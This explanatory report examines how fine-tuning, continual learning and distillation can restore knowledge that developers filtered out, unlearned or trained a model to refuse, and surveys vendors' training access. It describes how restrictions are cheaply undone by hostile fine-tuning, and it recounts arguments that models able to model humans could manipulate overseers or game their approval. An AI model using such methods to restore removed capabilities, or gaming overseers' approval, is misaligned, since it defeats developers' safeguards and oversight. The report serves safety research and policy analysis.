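# Training withheld knowledge back into AI models through fine-tuning, continual learning and distillation

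## What does it mean to withhold knowledge from a model, and how can a weight update put it back?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and almost everything it can state about the world, from the boiling point of ethanol to the usual notice period in a lease, comes from the documents its developer trained it on. If the developer leaves a subject out of those documents, or removes it through later training, the model will be weak on that subject but can still be strong on others. Researchers have tried this mostly with dangerous science, such as the biology of pathogens. The same could be done with institutional knowledge, which covers how economies, laws, markets, governments and organizations work, including the internal rules and practice of a particular organization. A model with such a gap is a restricted model, and the knowledge its developer deliberately left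 out or removed is withheld knowledge. Anyone with access to the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, can close the gap by training it further.

Suppose a company (the provider) trains and sells an engineering assistant that reads drawings, checks tolerances and writes control code, but leaves out knowledge of company law, finance and procurement. A manufacturer (the deployer) buys the assistant, and its engineers find that it cannot tell them whether a change of supplier needs a second signature. The manufacturer asks to train it on its own handbooks, contracts and support tickets. Although none of these is a textbook of law or economics, the handbooks set out who may approve what, the contracts are full of payment terms and liability caps, and the tickets record how staff get round the rules when a production line is down. This example is invented, but *Deep Ignorance*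 (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that organizations routinely fine-tune models on internal datasets.

### How training writes knowledge into weights

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training measures how much probability went to the token that really came next. For a text of T tokens the loss is

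L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the weights. The loss is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. One step of gradient descent then changes the weights in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose the manufacturer's handbook says "Orders above €50,000 need the signature of the treasurer," and the model gives "treasurer" a probability of 0.02. The loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The gradient on the token's raw score is the probability minus one, −0.98, so the training step raises that score and lowers the score of each rival token in proportion to its probability. The correction passes back through the layers and changes every weight that contributed. If repeated steps on this and similar sentences bring the probability to 0.6, the loss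 falls to about 0.5. The fact exists only as a changed tendency to continue certain sentences in a certain way, not as a record in a database.

A model can learn new facts at any stage of training. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training data, tracked a model through pretraining, the long first phase on a huge body of text. The model learned and forgot facts throughout, and it learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest.

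A lower loss does not guarantee that a model can use a fact, though. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) let models take one gradient step after every 128 tokens of a book. Models with the standard attention design ended with 5–8% lower loss. Saka also cut long documents down to their last part and tested whether the updated weights could supply the missing answers. The updates recovered none of the lost accuracy. The models had learned style and vocabulary instead. A single pass over the manufacturer's handbooks might likewise teach the assistant to sound like the manufacturer well before it can apply the approval rules.

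A weight update is any change to a model's stored parameters after its original training. The most common kind is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The data is often prompts paired with good answers, and the loss is then computed only on the answers. Continued pretraining is fine-tuning on plain documents with the original next-token loss, so the manufacturer could train the model on its contracts without reformatting them.

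A LoRA adapter reduces the number of parameters that an update has to train. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the number of trainable parameters drops from 16.8 million to about 131,000. The deployer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it permanently into the weights.

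Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In logit distillation, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Continual learning keeps updating a model's weights on new data or experience while the model is in use. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, writing twenty invented facts into a model one at a time and merging a new LoRA adapter after each.

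### Never learned, trained away, or refused

What a weight update has to accomplish depends on how the provider made the restriction.

With data filtering, the developer removes documents or individual tokens on a subject before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content down to single tokens. In one variant, the model still reads the medical word in context, but the training code discards the gradient for it, which is equivalent to removing that word's term from the loss. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Fine-tuning a filtered model therefore has to teach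 it the missing facts from new data, because the weights do not hold them.

In practice, filters miss some of the knowledge they target. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Models can learn even from small scraps of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, acquired basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Institutional knowledge is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of medicine or weapons, because novels contain divorce settlements, news stories contain bankruptcies, and an engineering standard cites the law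 that makes it binding.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but poorly for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Filing deadlines and rules on directors' duties seem to be precise knowledge of this kind. A general sense of how organizations behave seems broader, and no filtering result on pathogens or medicine shows whether a developer could keep it out of a model.

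Unlearning is extra training meant to remove knowledge a model already has. RMU, the method Rathi and Radford used for comparison, trains the model so that its internal activity on forbidden text lines up with a random direction, while its activity on other text stays the same. Much of the knowledge survives. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in place. Fine-tuning an unlearned model therefore only has to restore the knowledge, which takes less data or compute than teaching it from scratch. The data or compute a restricted model needs to match an unrestricted one on the withheld subject is its recovery cost. Rathi and Radford's largest unlearned model needed up to 13 times fewer tokens than its filtered counterpart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*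 (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

The weakest restriction is refusal, where the developer trains the model to decline questions on a subject without removing the knowledge. Fine-tuning then only has to undo the refusals. The examples don't need to contain the facts, and it may be enough for them to show the assistant answering.

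If the provider only trained the manufacturer's assistant to decline questions about procurement, fine-tuning it on a batch of tickets could restore access to everything it learned about the subject in pretraining, including the contract law of countries where the manufacturer has never traded. If the provider had instead filtered procurement out of the pretraining data, the assistant would learn mostly what is in the tickets.

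### Why anyone would withhold knowledge of institutions

The idea of withholding knowledge from a model grew out of a worry about what AI systems learn about people. In early 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* urged researchers to put more effort into powerful AI systems without "human models", meaning learned representations of human preferences, thought or behaviour.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system has a model of human judgement. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and its engineers test it on fake city data and think the designs look good. If the system has no model of human judgement, their approval is decent evidence that the designs are good. If it does have one, it may have found what the engineers approve of, and a plan that merely looks sound is often easier to produce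 than one that is sound. Their approval is then no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers. As the student's score rises, it reveals less about how well they know the subject.

In their view, a system with an accurate picture of human psychology would need little change to start manipulating people or hiding what it is doing. They also worried about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's objective, it is better for that objective to concern abstract puzzles than human wishes.

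Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a design called STEM AI. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses tools that inspect its internals to make sure it is not reasoning about anything else. Such a model should be much less able to deceive its operators. Hubinger did not think the restriction was enough by itself, because a model confined to technical problems could still build another model without that restriction.

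Neither text mentions procurement rules or company law, so applying their arguments to institutional knowledge is an extrapolation. The manipulation argument extends fairly well, because people use contracts, budgets and approval chains to get others to act, and a system ignorant of these would struggle to hire a contractor or move money unnoticed. The audit argument extends less well, because a system would learn little from a tax code about what a reviewer finds convincing.

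More recent papers take the same general approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats limiting a system's generality as one way to make it controllable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes narrow agents, trained on a limited dataset or distilled from a general model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "knowledge-limited" among the claims a developer can make when arguing that a system is safe.

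The main objection is that useful work needs some of the missing knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant raise it themselves, since it is hard even to state the problem of designing the transit system without describing the people who will ride it. Hubinger concedes that working only on technical problems could "massively limit the applicability" of an advanced system, though protein folding alone might be very valuable. A STEM AI would also be useless for research on aligning AI with human wishes, because it is safe only as long as it does not think about humans.

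*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) transcribes a debate between Garrabrant and the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah. Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on the task its developers set it. He was happy to see AI pushed towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but doubted that a plan with very little human modelling would succeed. He said that human overseers who judge how a system reasons, and not just its results, inevitably teach it something about humans. Garrabrant replied that inspectors might learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but had little hope that they could tell honest modelling of people from manipulation.

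If Shah is right about tasks, there is pressure to loosen the engineering assistant's restriction from the day it is sold, because the assistant can check tolerances without knowing company law but needs it to choose a supplier. The provider also has a commercial reason to loosen the restriction, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that limits on capabilities can hinder commercial objectives. Kumar and Garrabrant thought a developer should probably decide early whether a system will model humans, and then have it do so either very well or not at all. A customer with training access can reverse that decision later and leave the system modelling humans badly.

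### The same handbook in the prompt

The manufacturer could leave the weights alone and put the relevant handbook page into the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. This works even on a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a 1,000-question test on biological threats and found that their filtered models did well on it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

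Knowledge in a document store is easier to control than knowledge in the weights. The store's operator can check who is asking, log every page sent and remove a contract on the day it expires. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could open a store of sensitive knowledge to trusted users only. None of these controls apply to knowledge in the weights, and no retrieval log shows when the model uses it. That knowledge also remains available in every later session and task. An assistant trained on a procurement manual can use its approval thresholds when an engineer asks it to split an order for bearings, even if nobody would have thought to attach the manual.

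Models usually recall facts better from a prompt than from training. O'Neill and colleagues' original model answered 4% of questions about the invented facts without help and 91% with the fact in its prompt. The grading scale also accepted partly relevant answers. When Saka trained facts into the weights with the next-token loss, models recalled 30% of them in a chat, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt. The training also lowered their scores on a test of school mathematics by 36 to 38 percentage points.

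A provider should not count on that handicap. Saka also tried context distillation, which trains a model to give the same judgements without a statement in its prompt as it gave with the statement there. Two models trained this way scored 0.83 and 0.88, against 0.84 and 0.88 with the statement in the prompt, and they did not get worse at mathematics. The statements were simple rules about triples of whole numbers, far simpler than a procurement manual. Still, the gap in these experiments between training a statement into the weights and putting it in the prompt came largely from the training method, and a deployer can choose a better one.

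## What training access do customers get, and why do they want it?

How much knowledge a deployer can train into a restricted model depends first on the kind of training the provider allows. In 2026, the options range from uploading a file of training examples to downloading the whole model. None of the models now offered this way has had institutional knowledge deliberately withheld, but the provider of a restricted model would have to choose among the same arrangements.

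### Six levels of access

Hosted supervised fine-tuning gives the customer the least control. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the process for Google's Gemini models. The customer writes a file of example prompts with the answers it wants, uploads it to Google's storage service, picks a base model and starts the job. It can also set the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the size of the adapter. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. After training, the customer sends requests to the tuned model on Google's servers. The manufacturer with the engineering assistant could use this method, but it would first have to turn its handbooks into questions and answers.

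In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers instead of example answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring program gives each a number between −1 and 1, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Google Cloud suggests using a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. Customers can combine up to 16 scoring functions, including their own program hosted at a web address. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, the training changes only a LoRA adapter.

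A customer could use scoring to teach a model institutional knowledge without giving it any document that states that knowledge. Suppose the manufacturer rewards the assistant whenever it sends an order above €50,000 to the treasurer. The assistant can learn the rule, but a provider that reads the prompts will find only a list of purchase requests. The method can only reinforce answers that the model already gives sometimes, so an assistant that had never learned what a treasurer does might seldom earn a reward.

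Low-level training services let customers write the training procedure. The AI company Thinking Machines sells one called Tinker. According to VentureBeat, users program their own loss functions and training loops while the company's machines do the computing. A customer could use Tinker for continued pretraining on plain contracts, or for the context distillation that worked well in Saka's experiments. It works on open-weight models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose developers have published the weights. Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure* notes that customers can download the weights they have trained. They have to upload their data to Thinking Machines, which promises not to train on it, according to *Tinker Is a Hosted Fine-Tuning Service for Open Source LLMs*. The service is under active development, with seven releases between 25 October and 24 November 2026 listed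 in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Python SDK*.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, goes further with Nova Forge, which gives customers checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models. These are copies of the weights saved partway through training. A customer with a large body of plain text can start from a pretraining checkpoint, when the model is "at its peak for learning new domains". A customer with less text can start from a later checkpoint, where a lower learning rate changes the model less. Nova Forge can also mix the customer's documents with training data selected by Amazon, so that the model keeps its general abilities while it learns the new material.

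Developers usually add refusals and unlearning near the end of training, so a customer who starts from a restricted model's pretraining checkpoint would get data filtering as the only safeguard. The provider would also have to filter any data it mixes into the customer's training data, or it would put the withheld knowledge back.

The French company Mistral AI sells the full sequence of training through *Mistral Forge*, starting with pretraining on a company's internal documents, followed by supervised training and reinforcement learning. Customers can run all of it in their own data centres. VentureBeat reported at the launch in March 2026 that customers who do this pay a licence fee, and that Mistral can lend them its researchers. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told the outlet that when customers train on their own machines "we don't see anything of it". Customers don't need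 much expertise, since a coding agent can prepare synthetic data and run the training jobs from instructions in plain English.

Customers who can download a model's weights don't need a training service, and can train the model on any data, by any method. Mistral released one such model, Mistral Small 4, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in the same week it launched Forge. Customers without their own machines can use a hosted service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes one that offers adapter training, full fine-tuning and distillation from a larger teacher for open models such as Llama 3.1.

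| Level of access | What the customer supplies | Which weights change | Does the seller see the data? | Who holds the result? | Checks described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted supervised fine-tuning at Google Cloud | Prompts with model answers | An adapter | Its service reads the uploaded file | Google hosts it for the customer | Optional tests of answer quality |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning at Google Cloud | Prompts and scoring functions | An adapter | It receives the prompts, but the scoring can run in the customer's own program | Google hosts it for the customer | The customer's scores and optional tests |
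| Tinker, as VentureBeat and Sacra describe it | Any dataset, loss function and training loop | Those of an open-weight model | The customer uploads it | The customer can download it | A waiting list during the early trial |
| Nova Forge from AWS | Plain text, example answers or scoring functions | An adapter or all weights, from a chosen checkpoint | Data stays in the customer's AWS account | It stays in the customer's AWS account | "Responsible AI tools" for the customer to use |
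| Forge from Mistral AI | Internal documents, code, records and feedback | Potentially all | Not if the customer trains on its own machines | The customer | The customer's own evaluations |
| Downloadable weights | Anything | Any or all | No | The customer | None |

The checks in the table mostly measure whether the training worked. None is designed to detect whether the customer has taught the model something its developer left out, as would be expected where the developer left nothing out.

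### OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled back

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped taking jobs from organizations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped taking them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will stop working when the base models are switched off, and OpenAI plans to switch off GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January. Unless a customer can arrange dedicated capacity, a model trained on the last permitted day will run for about a week. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that customers will then have no OpenAI base model to retrain on.

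Reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI is, in effect, already gone. A customer wrote in the company's forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that o4-mini was the only model available for it, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By contrast, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, had extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers in February, according to a company blog post by davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*.

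Anthropic has given customers little access to fine-tuning. On 1 November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general access to fine-tuning for one small model through Amazon's Bedrock service, which was then the only managed way to fine-tune any Claude model. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists that model as "Legacy" in AWS's main regions from 10 March 2026, which means it accepts no new fine-tuning jobs there. AWS withdrew the model from those regions altogether on 10 September. Shankaran, the founder of the software company CallSphere, writes that customers cannot fine-tune any later Claude model. In May, Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, still listed Claude on Bedrock as an alternative for OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* leave the option open by stating that the company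 "may offer" fine-tuning.

Google is expanding access, though not to its best models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for three of the smaller Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. In the week before the first date and in the weeks between the two, Google released four Gemini 4 models, whose long feature lists don't include tuning. Some customers had waited a while even for this limited access. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a company running a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production asked where it could move before Google retired that model in June.

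Customers therefore cannot train the strongest closed models through any of the standard services described here. This helps providers keep restrictions in those models. Customers who still want to train a model can use smaller closed models or open weights, and Sawers notes that the usual adapter methods remain fully available for open weights. A withdrawal like OpenAI's may move some retraining to places where no provider can monitor it.

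### What the sellers offer to train in

Mistral AI's launch text describes much of the knowledge that a restricted model lacks. Mistral says companies run on internal knowledge that includes compliance policies, operational processes and "years of institutional decisions". It proposes that government agencies train models on regulatory texts and administrative procedures, and that banks train them on compliance frameworks and risk procedures. Reinforcement learning is meant to align agents with internal policies. Mistral wants the resulting agents to work as "operational components of enterprise systems", choosing tools and making decisions within the customer's rules.

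Other companies have made the same pitch. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) promised better results from "encoding company and domain knowledge" in the model. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* quoted Thomson Reuters, which serves lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and compliance staff and planned to tune Claude on its industry expertise. OpenAI's 2025 guide for businesses, which Sawers quotes, compared fine-tuning, which fits a GPT model to an organization's data and needs, to tailoring an off-the-rack suit.

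All of this is sales copy, which is good evidence of what sellers think companies will pay for but not of how well a model learns a risk procedure. The customer stories are more technical than the slogans. Ericsson used Mistral's service to translate old code written in an internal language, and a hedge fund used it for a proprietary programming language. The chip maker GlobalFoundries trained a Nova model on its own codebase. A few stories come close to institutional knowledge. Sony, another Nova Forge customer, is training an agent for its review and assessment process, and AWS says a small open model beat two Claude models at analysing energy markets after training on 86,000 rows of data.

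### Do most customers need it?

Many people in the industry think fine-tuning is not worth the effort. Google Cloud, which sells it, tells customers to start with prompting and to tune only if they still need to. It recommends supervised fine-tuning mainly for fixed output formats, classification, extracting names and figures, and matching a style or tone, which are matters of form more than knowledge. OpenAI gave a similar reason for closing its service. In the email that Sawers quotes, it told developers that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

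Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who thinks fine-tuning works but costs too much and takes too long compared with careful prompts and good tools. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize says a small elite of companies trains models more than ever, with dedicated teams and their own computing clusters, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged.

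The few public usage figures are consistent with this. In its February post, Microsoft said it had "hundreds of customers" for fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that they had together put trillions of tokens through the models. Google Cloud links to a post whose title also mentions hundreds of organizations fine-tuning Gemini. Hundreds is a small number for services that any business can buy, but the token count suggests that some of Microsoft's customers use their models heavily.

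Salamanca, who sells training, disagrees. She told VentureBeat that some customers have problems that "no MCP server would ever solve". MCP is the standard way of connecting a model to outside tools and documents. She thinks even customers who build agents need to train patterns of reasoning and knowledge of particular kinds of document into their models.

OpenAI's argument against fine-tuning is weaker for restricted models, because it concerns models that already know what an invoice is and why a company might want two signatures on it. A prompt to such a model only has to add the local details. A prompt to the manufacturer's restricted assistant would also have to supply the background with every request. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions from a passage in the prompt, so retrieval may be enough for looking up a rule. But an agent that handles purchasing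 all day would need many such passages, and Google lists shorter prompts, which reduce cost and delay, among the benefits of tuning. Deployers of restricted models may therefore want training more often than the customers OpenAI describes, though no usage figures exist to test this.

### Where a provider could still enforce a restriction

A provider that hosts both the training and the finished model can inspect the uploaded data, test the tuned model before release and refuse to run it. It can also withdraw the model later, as OpenAI will do with every fine-tuned GPT-4o in January. These powers don't guarantee that inspection and testing would catch withheld knowledge being trained back in, and reinforcement fine-tuning makes inspection harder.

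Selling through a cloud company complicates this. When AWS offered fine-tuning of Claude, it trained a copy of the model that only the customer could access. Anthropic's terms state that the technology it supplies for such platforms gives it no access to the customer's part of the system, so AWS would have to enforce any restriction on Anthropic's behalf. Contracts can change this, and the same terms already let Anthropic keep and review inputs and outputs for designated models, even when a customer uses them through a cloud platform.

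Amazon both develops the models for Nova Forge and runs the cloud service, so it could in principle refuse a dataset or withhold the early checkpoints. But it has told customers that their data and models stay in their own accounts, and a serious check would require looking inside those accounts. With Tinker, Thinking Machines receives the data and runs the training, so it could stop a job. It loses that control once the customer downloads the weights. The developer of the original open model has no such control at any point.

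When customers train on their own machines, as Mistral allows, the provider has only its contract to rely on, and if the weights are openly licensed it may not have a contract to rely on either. VentureBeat notes that demand for private training is strongest in defence, intelligence, finance and healthcare, where organisations may be unable to send documents to an outside cloud. Banks and government agencies have a lot of institutional knowledge to train into a model. If they insist on using their own machines, the provider of a restricted model will have to turn them away or give up its means of enforcing the restriction.

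## How much data does it take to train institutional knowledge into a model?

Suppose the manufacturer's handbook has 200 pages of 500 words each. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, that is 130,000 tokens. By comparison, leading open models are trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024).

If the manufacturer continues pretraining the engineering assistant on the original handbook, the assistant will learn little from it. If another language model first rewrites the handbook into a few hundred times as much text, the assistant can learn a good part of its contents, and the computing time may cost less than a thousand dollars. Teaching a model a whole field such as law takes much more data, and developers have used tens of billions of tokens to do it.

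### Why a model learns little from one reading

A single training step raises the probability of the right answer only slightly, so a model has to see a fact many times to learn it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to pretraining data. Each exposure produced a small update, which faded unless the fact appeared again. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. By comparison, the manufacturer's handbook probably states most of its rules once.

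The wording of the training text also has to vary, so training on the same pages a thousand times isn't enough. O'Neill and colleagues compared two ways of training a single invented fact into a model, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." One repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats. The other used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They then asked new questions and graded the answers twice. The strict grade required the right conclusion, while the lenient grade also accepted an answer that only contained the fact.

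Models trained on the repeated sentence scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient grade than on the strict one. They could often state the fact but not say whether a Zorvathine vessel would survive liquid nitrogen. The gap was only 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. Repeating the sentence more times did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. Training on 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or paraphrase the fact, not apply it, cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. A deployer can therefore get much of the benefit from rewording alone, which a language model can do automatically.

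Models also tend to learn a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." When the models were given the description and had to supply the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely. Golovneva and colleagues reduced it by also training on each text backwards, with names and other chosen phrases kept in their original word order.

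The manufacturer's assistant could have the same problem. After it learns that orders above €50,000 need the treasurer's signature, it might correctly identify who signs a €60,000 order but omit signing large orders from a list of the treasurer's duties. The simplest remedy is to train it on text that states the rule both ways.

### How much space a fact takes up

The best-known measurement of how much knowledge a model's weights can hold is in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people and measured the stored knowledge in bits. The number of bits in a fact depends on how many values it could have taken. A university drawn at random from a list of 300 contains log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16. Models of all sizes held about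 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 after 100 exposures.

Later measurements give other figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which leave nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8. A summary in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4. The figure evidently depends on the material and the training.

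For a single handbook, the differences hardly matter. If it contains 4,000 separate rules and details, each picking out one of a thousand possibilities (about 10 bits), it holds about 40,000 bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, that would fill 20,000 parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters has 400,000 times as many. The manufacturer will have trouble giving the model enough varied examples of each rule long before the model runs out of capacity.

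Mixing in other text can make it harder for a model to learn facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li diluted useful text with seven times as much junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, because the models learned to prioritize the marked text without being told to. These were small models trained close to their capacity, so the effect could be milder in a large model. Still, a manufacturer that trains on five years of support tickets along with its handbook would probably benefit from labeling the handbook pages.

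### Turning a small corpus into a large one

Yang and colleagues developed a method called EntiGraph for teaching a model the contents of a small set of documents. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, which may be people, places, things or concepts. In the manufacturer's handbook these might include the treasurer, the purchase order and the approved-supplier list.
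2. The language model receives the document again with two or three of the entities, and writes a passage on how they relate in that document. It repeats this for many different pairs and triplets.
3. The developer trains the target model on all of these passages by continued pretraining, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting.

The second step easily produces variety because the number of combinations of entities grows much faster than the number of entities. A document with 100 entities has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets.

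Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo expanded these into 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on the result. They then asked the model 4,609 four-choice questions without showing it the texts. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4 answering from memory. Training on the original texts alone lowered accuracy. Training on simple paraphrases raised it, but each extra million tokens of paraphrases added less accuracy than an extra million from EntiGraph.

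It may seem odd that a model can learn more from text that adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model, in which each entity is a point and each relation stated in the source is an arrow between two points. Training on the source teaches only the arrows, which cover a small share p of all pairs. Each synthetic passage picks a pair at random and, if a chain of arrows connects them, spells out the chain and the link between its two ends. After t passages, the share of pairs that the model knows is approximately

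Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here C is the share of pairs that a chain connects. The sum divides these pairs into groups, where μ(k) is the size of a group and aₖ is the chance that one passage fills in a given pair in that group. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then slowly, and levels off near p + C. If entities have arrows to two others on average, C is about 0.64 in a large corpus, so roughly a third of all pairs can't be filled in, however much text the developer generates.

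According to this account, synthetic text can teach only what the handbook states or implies. In practice, an unrestricted model writing the passages may add information about treasurers and suppliers from its own training, which is another way for withheld knowledge to enter the training data.

Later work has made the process simpler and cheaper. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the entity lists with seven fixed prompts for a language model, including instructions to explain the text like a teacher, draw out its implications or write a case study. On Yang and colleagues' texts, this method reached 57.0% accuracy with the same number of synthetic tokens. The model that wrote the passages cost about one-fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo.

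Their most striking result came from training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on text it wrote itself from 200 short Wikipedia passages, with no help from a stronger model. Before training, it answered 31.3% of questions about the passages correctly. Accuracy rose to 58.2% with five synthetic samples per passage, 70.7% with 27, 87.7% with 22 million tokens in total, and 91.3% with 120 million tokens, 4,000 times the length of the originals. The last 100 million or so tokens added less than four points. The same model scored 91.4% with the passages in its prompt, so training had closed almost the whole gap.

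With enough text, even a crude method like plain rephrasing reached 86.9% on these passages. SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text, did best at small scale but stalled at 74.2% because its output became repetitive.

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used less source material and much less synthetic text. They took 117 news articles about events after Llama 2 7B's training cutoff and made 1 to 40 rewrites of each. Training on the articles alone brought a modest gain. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of rewrites, and with rewrites in four styles it ended up close to the model's accuracy when the right article was in its prompt. One style was questions and answers, which may have resembled the test, and the gains were smaller without it. For plain paraphrasing,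 Llama 2 did about as well when trained on its own rewrites as on GPT-4o's.

Training on more tokens also started to weaken the model's older abilities. Average scores on seven unrelated tests rose at first, then tended to fall as the token count grew.

### What fits in a LoRA adapter

Many services that sell fine-tuning train only a LoRA adapter, so it matters whether an adapter is big enough to hold institutional knowledge. Early evidence was discouraging. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of computer code. Their best adapter, of rank 256, scored 0.224 on a programming test at the end of training. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, scored nearly the same after 4 billion tokens and reached 0.263 after 20 billion. On a much smaller set of programming questions and answers (73 million tokens),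 the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Training adapters also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

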